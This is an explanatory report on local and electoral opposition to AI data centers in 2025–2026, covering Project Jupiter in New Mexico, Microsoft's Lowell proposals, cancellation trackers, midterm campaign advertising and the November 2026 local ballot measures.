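Project Jupiter, the OpenAI and Oracle campus in Santa Teresa, depended on a county vote about taxes. On 19 September 2025 the Doña Ana County commissioners voted 4–1 to approve $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds for the 1,400-acre site, according to KUNM (2025). In a typical deal of this kind, the company finds a buyer for the bonds and repays them itself, while the county holds title to the property to exempt it from property tax. The $165 billion is therefore a limit on how much investment can get this treatment, not an amount the county spends.

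State Representative Micaela Lara Cadena, a Democrat, told NPR that the public had known about the proposal for less than a month, and objected to adding a large water user in a county suffering from drought (Michigan Public, 2026). Nearby residents also worried about air pollution and noise. Jose Saldaña, who already lives less than two miles from a landfill, told Truthout that health was the biggest concern. Other critics said the project's gas plant exploited a loophole in the state's clean energy law.

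El Chuqueño's *The Santa Teresa Data Center* found that contractors had filed notice for a construction stormwater permit the day before the vote. The timing is only weak evidence that the result was fixed, since builders often file paperwork early to save time.

In October a community group, the Empowerment Congress of Doña Ana County, and two residents sued. According to KVIA, they challenged the bonds and two other ordinances that gave the project economic development funding, including money for its permit fees. Courthouse News' *Nonprofit sues to block $165 billion OpenAI data center* reported that construction had begun the week before the suit. A judge refused to dismiss the case in March 2026, but by then the developers had spent hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers start early partly because a judge would have more to undo the longer a lawsuit takes.

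Oracle first responded to worries about electricity bills by planning to keep its New Mexico campus off the local grid. In March, *Building a Sustainable Future in New Mexico* (Pitcock, 2026) promised that the company would pay all of the campus's energy costs and run it on its own gas-fired power. This removed the objection about bills but strengthened the one about air pollution, because the exhaust would be local. After thousands of critical public comments, the developers changed their power plans, and in July Oracle urged the state to approve an updated air permit application (Oracle, *New Mexico Environment Department Letter*, 2026).

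In October, Oracle executives gave reporters a tour of the construction site while the permit proceeding was delayed again, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026). Opponents had lost the local vote, but the air permit was still delaying the project in early November.

### Why secrecy matters

Companies have ordinary reasons for secrecy. A landowner who learns that the buyer is Microsoft will ask for more money, and a rival may try to secure the same power supply. Companies therefore often buy land through an intermediary and ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, which bar the officials from revealing the company's name or plans.

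Nondisclosure agreements keep residents from looking up how the company has behaved elsewhere or checking its demands for water and power. Officials who have signed them can't answer questions, so they look as if they are working for the developer. Sarah Mills, a planning specialist at the University of Michigan, told Bridge Michigan that residents generally enter the process after a developer has designed the project and applied. By then they may have little chance to change much, and secrecy leaves them even less time.

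Opposition in Lowell continued after Microsoft gave up its secrecy. The company named itself in January and released the township and the neighboring city from their nondisclosure agreements in February. Ryan Bennett, the business manager of a plumbers' and pipefitters' union, told FOX 17 that the company's greater openness had been "very helpful". But many people still didn't want a data center, whoever owned it, and opponents kept campaigning for a moratorium and began trying to recall officials.

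Openness can also bring a faster refusal. In October 2026 developers announced that they were exploring a site south of Lansing, and within days Delhi Township officials urged them to "cease all efforts" (House, 2026, *Michigan township rejects data center pitch before talks even begin*). Because the refusal came before anyone had paid for detailed designs or lawyers, both sides lost less than they did in Saline, though developers may still conclude that it is safer to keep quiet.

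### What companies offered

Microsoft said its updated rezoning requests in Lowell and nearby Gaines Township included binding commitments to forgo property tax abatements, pay its share of electricity and infrastructure costs, and use water-efficient designs. The tax commitment could be worth a lot of money, since developers in Ohio commonly get 75% of the tax on a new building waived. Microsoft also applied for a conditional rezoning, in which the promises an owner makes about the land become terms of the approval. In Dorr Township, where it already owned land, the company publicly supported a moratorium.

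Industry officials told Axios that companies would win these fights locally, with workforce programs, community funds and promises to pay for the power, water and infrastructure they use. In Saline, the community funds came out of a lawsuit, after the board had rejected the project. Residents there could reasonably see the money as compensation for losing, and it did little to calm them.

Outreach is also less effective when people don't believe the promises. Lebaron's prediction about the water agreement fits the distrust of developers found in the University of Virginia experiment. Mills advised local governments to get specific commitments on jobs and tax revenue in writing. Written commitments help only if someone can check them later, and Ohio, for example, keeps the yearly employment reports of its tax-exempt data centers confidential.

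### How many projects has opposition stopped?

Several organizations keep national counts. News outlets most often cite Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. It counts projects that are "blocked or delayed" amid local opposition. Heatmap uses public records and financial information to count cancellations (*Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026*). Relae, a newer tracker, reported 16 projects stopped in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*).

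| Tracker | What it counts | Period | Projects | Value, $ billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 2025 | 48 | 156 |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | January–March 2026 | 75 | 130 |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | April–June 2026 | 45 | 68 |
| Heatmap | Canceled | 2025 | 25 | no estimate |
| Heatmap | Canceled | 2026, to early October | no total | over 260 |
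| Relae | Stopped | July–September 2026 | 16 | 64 |

The Data Center Watch figures come from Fortune, Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that the 25 cancellations Heatmap counted in 2025 followed six in 2024 and two in 2023, and that the canceled projects would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts. The $64 billion for the third quarter comes from McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). Johnson gives the total since 2024 as $271 million, which must be a mistake for $271 billion.

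Delays make up much of the Data Center Watch total. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, lists $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones. A project that opens after a three-month delay for a hearing counts toward the same total as one that never opens.

The dollar values are less reliable than the counts because a few giant proposals dominate them. Project Jupiter's $165 billion is more than the Data Center Watch total for 2025, so that year's figure could have doubled if the Doña Ana County commissioners had rejected the project. Developers also have reasons to announce large numbers for projects they may never finish.

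The trackers disagree even about how many projects have been cancelled. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline had only nine cancellations in its database, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). That month, Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) identified four so far that year and four more projects that were unlikely to go ahead. By the end of March, Heatmap had counted more than 20 cancellations for the first quarter. Data Center Watch and Heatmap also sell detailed data to clients who worry about local opposition, so they have some commercial interest in finding a lot of it.

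Developers withdraw some projects for reasons other than protest. They often consider several sites for one data center and drop all but one. Some developers cannot find a tenant, a loan or enough power. Sightline found that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were late, and many projects run late without any protest. A company that withdraws for financial reasons may prefer to say it is responding to residents' concerns.

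A withdrawal is not always final. In December 2025 the developers of a $1 billion project in Howell Township, Michigan, withdrew their rezoning request "after listening carefully to the community", Planet Detroit (2025) reported. The township had adopted a six-month moratorium two weeks earlier, so protest very probably played a part. But developers could still apply during the moratorium and the board could waive it, according to The Livingston Post's *Opponents warn data center rezoning app withdrawal is ‘temporary relief’*. Opponents may also only displace a data center, because the developer can take the same servers to another county.

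### Moratoriums

A moratorium is easier to pass than a refusal because it lets a board delay a decision while it writes rules. By June 2026, the western Michigan townships of Dorr, Zeeland, Caledonia, Cascade and Solon had adopted one. Cleveland, Ohio, approved a temporary pause on new standalone data centers. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) described governments from Alaska to Florida acting before any developer had proposed a specific project.

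State legislatures moved more slowly. Legislators proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states in the first quarter of 2026, and Maine's came within one House vote of success, according to Data Center Watch. New York's governor imposed the first statewide moratorium in July. In September, Heatmap's *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) listed Ohio among the states that might be next. Proposals did not reliably become law, though, and Michigan's bills for a one-year halt were still in committee in June.

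### Who organizes

Most opposition groups are small and form around one site. Data Center Watch counted 396 of them at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later, according to Fortune (2026). Its next count was 843, spread across every state except Hawaii. Some of the jump may reflect a more thorough search, since the count doubled and then barely grew.

Larger organizations help the local ones. WGVU quoted one attendee, Marjorie Steele, warning the Lowell board about recalls. She runs the Economic Development Responsibility Alliance of Michigan, which was tracking fights in more than 34 communities. In New Mexico, the Empowerment Congress had lawyers from the New Mexico Environmental Law Center. Such groups can tell residents which deadline matters and what worked in nearby counties. Lowell's residents were already complaining before anyone knew Microsoft was involved, so this help doesn't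 mean that the larger groups created the opposition.

Steele told Bridge Michigan that people of different politics were raising concerns about the same projects. Amanda Litman, whose organization works with Democrats running for state and local office, told Keith (2026), in *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines*, that the anxiety was coming from red, blue and purple states. Opponents can work together because their immediate aim is narrow. Someone who wants to protect farmland from big corporations and someone who wants to cut carbon emissions can both ask a township board to vote no without agreeing on national AI policy. The alliance may be harder to keep together once the argument moves to the state capitol and people have to choose between a ban, a tax and a clean energy rule.

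Some opponents live far from the projects they oppose. One online petition against a Tennessee project drew more than 500,000 signatures in the second quarter, over a third of all those Data Center Watch counted. Construction unions often support the projects.

### The approvals nobody covers

The data center projects in Lowell, Saline and Doña Ana County are well documented because people fought over them. A data center built in an existing industrial park after a short hearing gets little or no local coverage. Reading only about the fights makes opposition look more common than it is and makes it hard to judge how often opponents win.

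The national counts have a similar problem. Data Center Watch's 120 disrupted projects in the first half of 2026 would be about 4% of the roughly 3,000 that were proposed or in progress. Yet the number it counted in the second quarter equaled more than half the number of large developments it began tracking in that period. The 4% figure is low partly because the 3,000 include small projects and ones that have not yet reached a public hearing. The second-quarter figure may be high because an organization looking for opposition is more likely to notice contested projects. To find the real success rate, a researcher would have to follow every application filed in a state in one year until it was approved, refused or withdrawn.

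## How candidates used the issue in 2026

Candidates for higher office began campaigning on the same complaints that residents were taking to township boards. Some did so in the November 2025 elections, a year before the midterms. In Georgia, two Democrats, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, unseated Republican members of the Public Service Commission, which sets utility rates. Hubbard had complained that big technology companies were getting "sweetheart deals" while residents paid much higher rates. In Virginia, Abigail Spanberger won the governorship after calling on technology companies to pay their "fair share" to strengthen the grid. Goldman (2025), in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*, counts New Jersey as a third case because its new governor, Mikie Sherrill, wanted data centers to help fund grid improvements.

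Nobody can tell from these results how many votes the data center issue changed. Goldman notes that no exit poll had asked about it, and Democrats did well generally that day. Georgia is the most suggestive case, because setting rates is the commission's main job. But voters angry about their power bills had reason to vote out the commissioners whatever they thought of data centers.

Early in 2026, E&E News' *Data centers have a political problem* reported that companies were nonetheless alarmed by such elections and were buying advertisements that presented data centers as a source of jobs. A new trade group was giving talking points to members of Congress and organizing visits to data centers. The Data Center Coalition had nearly tripled its lobbying spending.

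### Two records in Ohio

As lieutenant governor, Jon Husted led ribbon-cuttings for data centers and put out press releases celebrating them, according to Talking Points Memo's *The Ohio Republican Begging the Senate to Help Him*. In February 2019 he called Google's plan for a $600 million data center "great news for our state". He had taken office only the month before, so he probably had little to do with attracting that project. But he kept praising the industry for years, which gave an opponent many statements to quote.

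Sherrod Brown made heavy use of the issue. In an August interview carried by WYSU, he called Husted "the point man for these 230 or 240 new data centers in Ohio". Talking Points Memo counts 240 or more data centers in the whole state, so Brown's figure is roughly the total. They can't all be new or all be Husted's work, since Brown himself had welcomed Amazon's investments in central Ohio years before Husted became lieutenant governor.

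Husted's campaign and the Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC that backs Republican Senate candidates, publicized Brown's 2015 support for data centers. As Downs points out, the tax breaks cost less then. Brown could therefore fairly say that circumstances had changed, and Husted could have said the same about much of his own record.

### Brown's advertisements and Husted's replies

Brown released two television advertisements about data centers on 20 July, according to *Sherrod Brown aims to court anti-data center voters* (Parks, 2026). In one, the narrator says that Husted has "been called the face of data centers in Ohio", a label from a March Cleveland.com report, and asks who he is really working for. In another advertisement against Husted, quoted by PBS, the narrator says he spent years "aggressively recruiting" data centers.

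None of the lines that reporters quoted proposes a limit on data centers. Brown was attacking Husted's record and loyalties.

Brown also had the money to repeat the attack. Between 15 June and 9 August, his campaign spent about $11.2 million on advertising and Husted's spent $4.3 million, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026). Outside groups spent another $34.3 million on the race. By the second half of August, Brown had spent $2.4 million on broadcast television advertisements about data centers, more than any other advertiser in the country, according to *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026) by the tracking company AdImpact. The two sources cover different dates and media, so the exact share of his advertising money that went to data centers can't be calculated from them, but AdImpact thought data centers were a dominant theme of his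 broadcast campaign.

Husted responded by moving toward the critics' position. In late July, three weeks before the NRSC's memo, he said that new projects should no longer get the sales tax break he had once fiercely defended. He said the companies had "earned that backlash" because they had explained the benefits badly and hadn't offered to help residents, such as by paying local energy bills. He added that local governments and residents should make the decisions, and that the federal government should have little role in regulating data centers.

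He also denied having changed his mind. "It's not really a shift," he told Spectrum News in an interview quoted by MPR News, saying he had always held companies accountable by making them pay local property taxes. That defense is weak in Ohio, where local governments usually waive most of that tax. His spokeswoman, Amy Natoce, told Downs that Brown had three decades in Congress to act and did nothing.

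Husted made his case on data centers in interviews and, from September, on the Senate floor. He was not running advertisements on the issue when NPR looked at the race in August.

### The Ratepayer Protection Act

On 16 September the House of Representatives passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, led the bill. Husted had introduced a similar bill in the Senate, but he took up the House version because it could go straight to the president if the Senate passed it.

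He first asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and the request failed within a day or so of the House vote (Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026)). Republican leaders then gave the bill one of the Senate's last votes before members left to campaign. On 30 September, the motion to take it up got 57 votes to 43, short of the 60 it needed. The four Democrats who supported it were Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock (Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026)).

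The bill would have required state utility regulators to consider a federal standard under which very large customers pay for the grid upgrades they need. Regulators would have had one year to start and two years to finish, and could then have declined to adopt the standard. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless" and said his party wanted a requirement. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, had a bill directing the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to write binding rules.

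John Thune, the Republican majority leader, said Democrats only wanted to deny Republicans a win. He had a point, since nearly every House Democrat had voted for the bill two weeks earlier. According to an Associated Press report, published by Broadband Breakfast as *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026), Democrats both thought the bill too weak and knew that passing it could help Husted.

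Husted told the Senate that the bill was the only option left that day for lowering electricity prices. But it was unlikely to lower anyone's electricity costs soon. Ohio's regulators could have taken until the fall of 2028 to decide, and they had already approved AEP Ohio's tariff, which protects other customers from some of the same costs. The bill also did not address PJM's capacity prices. As the Associated Press described it, Heinrich's bill was also about grid upgrades, so it would not have addressed capacity prices either.

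The bill's defeat still gave Republicans a new line of attack for the last weeks of the campaign, according to a Reuters report that KSL carried as *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs*. Reuters also described Husted as trailing Brown by then.

### How candidates moved in other races

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, celebrated a $40 billion investment by Google in November 2025 and called his state "the epicenter of AI development". His Democratic challenger, Gina Hinojosa, later ran an advertisement in which someone asks a chatbot why their electric bill is going up, and the chatbot blames Abbott and data centers. In August 2026 Abbott ordered the state's utility commission to audit data centers seeking approval before they could go ahead. He also promised to take away a tax break worth more than $1 billion a year, PBS reported. Abbott had begun changing his position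 before Hinojosa's advertisement ran, according to the New York Times report in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, said in June 2025 that he was proud of Amazon's plan to invest $20 billion in data centers in the state. On 18 August 2026, the date on the NRSC's memo, he signed an order that ended fast-track permits for data centers and required local approval. *Trump calls data center opponents ‘backwards and poor’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Shapiro's Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, attacked the Amazon deal in her first television advertisement and accused him of trying to "gaslight" voters. Shapiro's own advertisement called Garrity the "number one fan of data centers". Voters probably saw his far more often, since his campaign spent about $8.9 million on advertising of all kinds from mid-June to early August, while Garrity's spent about $50,000.

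Tom Tiffany, a Republican congressman running for governor of Wisconsin, called data centers "exciting new technology" in January. By August he was running a television advertisement against "Data Center David Crowley", his Democratic opponent. It included a clip of Crowley saying that Wisconsin could become an AI and data hub for the whole world. But both candidates wanted stricter regulation and neither wanted a moratorium, according to Bedayn and colleagues. Crowley said communities should have a veto, while Tiffany wanted to repeal the state's tax break, a step Crowley had not proposed. Francesca Hong, a democratic socialist who narrowly lost the Democratic primary to Crowley, did want a moratorium.

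Both nominees for the US Senate in Michigan supported a moratorium. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat, called for state and federal moratoriums a few days before his August primary, according to Axios. Mike Rogers, the Republican, had been saying that data centers needed to pay for their energy, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June. By late August he wanted a one-year statewide halt, according to Newsweek's *Republicans Turn on Data Centers After GOP Warns of Election Risk* (2026). A senator can vote for a federal moratorium but can't impose a state one. The NRSC's favored contrast with a Democrat who wants to stop construction didn't fit this race, because Rogers also wanted to stop it for at least a year.

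On 18 August the Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, campaigned in Michigan with Representative Tom Barrett and warned that a broad moratorium was "kind of a dangerous prospect right now". The next day Barrett began running an advertisement saying he had stood up to his own party by voting against giving tax dollars to data centers. Barrett's Democratic opponent, William Lawrence, had not planned to campaign on data centers, but voters kept bringing them up, Keith reported.

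In the race for governor of Ohio, both candidates wanted to stop data center projects until developers offered better terms. Amy Acton, the Democrat, proposed a "conditional moratorium" to make data centers pay all their utility costs, use only union labor for construction and bring jobs to former industrial areas. In August her Republican opponent, Vivek Ramaswamy, pledged to halt new approvals by executive order until a new state law took effect. The law would require a data center to cover the electricity bills of people living nearby and lower their property taxes. Acton said Ohio could not rely on Ramaswamy to protect communities from "his fellow big-tech billionaires".

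Promises like these are easy for a candidate to make before an election. The orders that Abbott and Shapiro signed are better evidence of a real change, because both men were already in office and the orders affected developers.

### Trump's defense of data centers

Donald Trump continued to support data centers while some candidates backed away from them. At the White House on 19 August, the day the press reported the NRSC's memo, he said that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" a data center, because the jobs and taxes were "enormous". He conceded only that data centers could use "a little public relations help", which was close to the NRSC's own view of the problem.

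About two weeks later he was harsher, writing in a social media post reported by Gioino that communities rejecting data centers were choosing to be "backwards and poor". He called the industry the "Golden Goose" and said China "could not be happier" about the opposition.

Trump's case is strongest on the national economy. Gioino reports that investment in AI computing infrastructure reached about 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice the share a year earlier. Trump's claim about jobs is true mainly during construction.

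He had earlier accepted part of the critics' case, saying it was "only fair" for companies to cover their electricity costs. But he criticized Republicans who went further, and he called Abbott's new policy "a mistake".

Democrats used Trump's words against Republicans almost immediately. In Nevada, Aaron Ford, the Democratic candidate for governor, said that Trump and Governor Joe Lombardo were in "lockstep on data centers". James Henson, director of the Texas Politics Project at the University of Texas, told Bedayn and colleagues that the White House looked "tone deaf at best" and at worst indifferent to other Republicans' interests.

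Even people close to Trump attacked Democrats over data centers. In October, No Going Back PAC, an offshoot of his super PAC, MAGA Inc., used the issue in a mailer against Jamie Ager, a Democrat running for Congress in North Carolina. Raw Story called the mailer misleading in its headline, *Trump operatives caught torching his ‘Golden Goose’ in misleading attack mailer* (2026). The group evidently thought voters would hold a link to data centers against a candidate.

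### How many advertisements there were

Most of the published totals come from AdImpact's data, but they differ widely because analysts counted different things. AdImpact's staff review each advertisement and tag it with up to three political issues. NPR used the company's data to count every advertisement in races for governor, the House and the Senate that mentioned data centers.

| Count | Advertisements included | Total, $ million | Republican, $ million | Democratic, $ million |
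| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MPR News | Any mention, January–August | over 45 | over 22 | over 21 |
| AdImpact | Broadcast only, tagged with the issue, to late August | 7.6 | about 2.0 | about 5.5 |

An advertisement that mentions data centers as one of many criticisms of a candidate counts in full toward NPR's total, but AdImpact may not tag it as a data center ad if three other issues are more prominent. NPR's total also does not appear to be limited to broadcast television.

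The even party split in NPR's figures is largely due to Georgia. The state accounted for about 30% of all the spending (roughly $13.5 million) and more than half of the Republican spending (at least $11 million), so in the rest of the country Democrats spent at least $18 million and Republicans $11 million or less. Democrats also ran more separate advertisements nationwide, 127 to 67.

Much of the Georgia money went into a fight among Republicans. Nine advertisements in the state's race for governor accounted for $12.8 million in spending, more than in any other contest. Six urged voters to reject Burt Jones, who was seeking the Republican nomination, and some cited data centers as an example of his alleged corruption. Counting all of that money as spending against data centers would overstate their role in the race.

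Both counts rose quickly over the summer. NPR found a handful of advertisements mentioning data centers in January, 62 in June, more than 110 in July and about 164 in August. These monthly figures add up to more than the number of separate advertisements, presumably because many ran for more than one month. About four-fifths of the year's 15,000 broadcast airings counted by AdImpact came after June.

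Races for governor attracted about $32 million of the $45 million, House races $8 million and Senate races $5.3 million. This makes sense, because states have far more say than Congress over where data centers go. In Ohio's Senate race, AdImpact found that Husted was the target of about $2 million in negative broadcast advertising on the subject, 72% of the national total. The NRSC was therefore writing about the candidate who had faced by far the most attacks of this kind, and other Republicans had less reason to expect as many.

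Data centers were a small part of political advertising. They made up 0.25% of the spending that AdImpact had tagged by issue and ranked 43rd of 78 issues, between foreign policy and fundraising. The Wesleyan Media Project, whose researchers watch television advertisements and record every issue mentioned, did not list data centers among the top issues for either party through 2 August. In Senate races, Democrats' advertisements most often mentioned policing, immigration and the cost of living, each in about 30% of airings. The project may have counted some data center advertisements under energy policy or the cost of living.

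Broadcast television also misses many smaller campaigns. *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) describes an Absecon Group analysis that found more than 700 candidates had run digital advertisements about data centers by late September. Bloomberg, which counted candidates for federal office and governor, found that at least 12 Republicans had run advertisements against data centers since December, nearly half of all the candidates who had done so, according to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Candidates Break With Trump as Polls Flash Warning*. The Absecon figure is so much higher that it must include many candidates for state and local office. Digital advertisements can cost very little, so the number of candidates is a better measure of how widely the theme spread than of how many voters saw it.

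Candidates in at least 45 states mentioned AI on their campaign websites, and data centers made up the largest share of their AI policies, according to a Washington Post analysis cited by PBS.

### The industry's response

By June, AI companies had put tens of millions of dollars into the midterms, supporting candidates who favored the industry and opposing some who wanted to regulate it. Little of that money seems to have gone to defending data centers publicly. AdImpact wrote in August that most broadcast ads on the subject attacked data centers or tied rival candidates to them. It named one exception, a positive ad from the Infrastructure Alliance of Texas that linked the state's data center growth to Abbott. Abbott may not have wanted that association, because he was by then trying to look tougher on the industry.

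Some people in technology blamed the industry for the public opposition. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, responding to the memo, called the issue "a powder keg" and said AI companies had failed at the basics of selling themselves.

Build American AI, the advocacy group that announced its campaign on 31 August, had $50 million, more than all the candidates and outside groups in NPR's count had spent in eight months on advertisements mentioning data centers. Axios reported that the money would pay for research and local organizing as well as persuading voters before November, and that the campaign would expand as state legislatures drew up bills for 2027.

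The industry group had already moved its message somewhat toward the critics' position. It held up Texas, Colorado and Georgia as models for other states and praised Abbott for making companies pay for what they consume. Trump had called Abbott's shift a mistake less than two weeks earlier. The group would have had little reason to side with the governor if it had expected to win the argument outright.

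The Data Center Coalition ran advertisements that defended data centers by name. Its national campaign, America Connects, used a local label in each state. *Data Centers Strike Back* (Crawford, 2026) describes a television advertisement from Virginia Connects that promised jobs, lower bills and clean energy. The Oregon version changed only the name of the state, so neither can have mentioned a local candidate. On one station in the Washington, DC, market, the group booked 267 airings for $243,425. They ran from 26 October to 15 November, and 12 of those 21 days came after the election, so the coalition evidently had incoming officials in mind as well as voters.

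The industry got some of its most favorable coverage without paying for it. Fox News' favorable coverage of data centers rose 420% after the NRSC's warning, according to *Fox News’ pro-data center coverage explodes 420% following GOP warning* (Collins, 2026). That is a little over five times the earlier amount, but the total could still be small. Critical coverage probably grew too, because data centers were in the news far more often by the fall. Comparing the favorable share of Fox's coverage before and after the memo would better show whether the network had changed its approach.

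### Doubts before election day

On 2 November, the day before the election, the New York Post reported that Democratic and Republican operatives had found that messages against data centers performed poorly with voters. Two days later, Reason magazine described the report and added that candidates had begun to talk about other things.

The operatives' conclusion contradicts the NRSC's August finding, and outsiders can't see the tests behind either one. The totals from NPR and AdImpact stop in August, so they don't show whether candidates later dropped the subject. Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) offers a little indirect support for the idea that they did. Its October releases highlighted the cost of living, taxes and a record amount of talk about government ethics in congressional advertising.

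The NRSC and the operatives could both have been right at different times, because by late October the attack was no longer new and candidates had copied each other's positions. Attacking an opponent for supporting data centers works best when the opponent still supports them, and in Michigan both Senate nominees' platforms included a moratorium.

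## Local votes on data centers in November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided dozens of local ballot measures on data centers. These votes show opinion on data centers more directly than the races for Congress and governor do, because they didn't involve a choice between candidates. Supporters of restrictions won all but one of the measures.

### How many measures there were

CNBC counted 41 ballot measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, also counted 41. Lundry, whose tracker followed the results on election night, counted 47. Some news reports gave 45 because officials were still counting votes in two of the 47 contests.

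Redbud Consulting's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), covers bans, limits on power use, referendums on rezoning, agreements with developers and advisory questions. It also includes rules that require voters to approve large developments, if they were written to stop a data center.

Ballotpedia covered the same kinds of measure as Lundry but found six fewer. The difference is entirely in moratoriums (three to Lundry's seven), advisory votes (nine to ten) and bans (17 to 18). Four of Lundry's six extra measures are moratoriums in Maine, where the state doesn't report the results of local questions, so Lundry had to get them from each town. CNBC's total matches Ballotpedia's, so it probably used the same list. CNBC described all 41 measures as restrictions, but 13 of those on Ballotpedia's list asked voters to allow or support data centers.

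Lundry's count of 47 is more complete, and the totals and averages below use it. These figures date from 8 November, before officials certified the results.

### Results by type of measure

Voters cast roughly 260,000 votes on the 47 measures, and 73% of those votes were for restricting data centers. The median share for restriction across the contests, which counts villages and cities equally, was 77%.

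| Type of measure | Number | Average vote to restrict | Average margin, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory votes | 10 | 81% | 62 |
| Votes on one project or site | 6 | 79% | 58 |
| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% | 56 |
| Moratoriums | 7 | 74% | 48 |
| Bans above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% | 42 |
| Procedural rules | 5 | 51% | 2 |
| Financial conditions | 1 | 87% | 74 |

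Advisory votes have no legal force, so people can cast a protest vote in one without consequence. But votes on particular projects could affect investments, and the average in those votes was only two points lower.

Total bans did seven points better than bans on large data centers alone, even though they are stricter. This is weak evidence that voters prefer a total ban, because different towns voted on each kind and there were only four total bans. One was in Alhambra, California, a city of 80,000 people near Los Angeles, where 83% voted to lock in an existing ban.

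The measure in the last row came from Perry, a village in northeastern Ohio. It requires the developer of a hyperscale data center to post a bond before receiving certain tax breaks. The bond works like insurance on the developer's promises of local tax revenue, according to The VW Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026).

Data centers lost all 13 contests in which a yes vote meant allowing or supporting them. Voters who are unsure about a measure often vote no, which would have hurt data centers in those contests. But in the other 34, a yes vote meant restricting data centers, and yes won 33 times, so a general preference for voting no can't explain both results.

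### When the ballot did not mention data centers

The average vote to restrict was 76% in the 38 measures with the words "data center" on the ballot and 64% in the nine without them. Lundry concludes that including the words mattered.

The averages suggest a different explanation. Five of the nine were procedural rules, such as requiring a public vote on big developments, and they averaged 51%. For all nine to average 64%, the other four must have averaged about 80%:

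(9 × 64 − 5 × 51) ÷ 4 ≈ 80

Four measures that left out the words did better than the average measure that included them. These were probably the four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio, where everyone knew what the developer wanted to build. Support was lower for measures that set up a general procedure, and the missing words may have had little to do with that.

Voters in Grove City, Ohio, passed one such procedure with 55% of the vote. It requires voter approval for any development that covers more than 50 acres or uses more than 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, a developer planned a data center at an old power plant, and the township could have a say in the project only by adopting zoning. The zoning measure passed with 53% of 627 ballots, the narrowest result of the night.

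People who dislike data centers can still have good reasons to oppose procedures like these. Zoning limits what farmers and other landowners can do with their property, and a rule for all large projects may also discourage a factory that the town wants. These contests are also not a randomized experiment, because different towns voted on different proposals.

### Wilmington and Ashville

In February 2026 the city council of Wilmington, in southwestern Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for a data center. The project was worth $6 billion, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Opponents petitioned for a referendum on the rezoning. They needed 1,122 valid signatures, or 35% of the city's turnout in the last election for governor, and filed 1,529.

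The developer's deal reportedly fell through over the summer, Lundry writes, but about 80% of voters still chose to overturn each of the four rezonings. By then, the votes mostly served to stop another developer from using the same land.

The votes did not ban data centers from Wilmington, and the council can still try to rezone other land. Residents had wanted a broader restriction, but the Ohio Supreme Court kept it off the ballot in September, according to *Ohio Supreme Court blocks Wilmington data center ballot measure* (Shakur, 2026). The residents said they would try again.

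In Ashville, a village south of Columbus, voters rejected their council's deal with the developer EdgeConneX for two data centers and a gas plant, also by about 80%. The practical effect is less clear than in Wilmington. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*, describes the vote as blocking the entire campus, which was already under construction. Bonatesta describes a narrower vote, on a summary of terms that guided the village's negotiations with the company. If Bonatesta is right, the village has lost those terms, but EdgeConneX may be able to continue any work it already has permits for.

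### The exception in Harwood

Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people near Fargo, rejected a measure on large industrial projects 325 to 105, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). The measure would have required an independent review, at least one public hearing, and written findings backed by "substantial" evidence before the city could approve such a project.

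The measure grew out of anger over Polaris Forge 2, a data center that the developer Applied Digital is building in Harwood for Oracle. The mayor, Blake Hankey, signed a nondisclosure agreement in July 2025. The public learned of the project in August, and the city council approved it in September. "It was like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer," said Amanda Swartz, a resident (Rogelberg, 2026). An Applied Digital executive said the company holds far more public meetings than the law requires.

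Michael Swartz, Amanda's husband, helped found Voices of Harwood, the group behind the measure. Hankey opposed it, arguing that it would affect other businesses and that a city of Harwood's size could not afford the reviews. The regional chamber of commerce and some residents paid for mailers against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Swartz complained that the summary on the ballot made the proposal sound more burdensome than it was.

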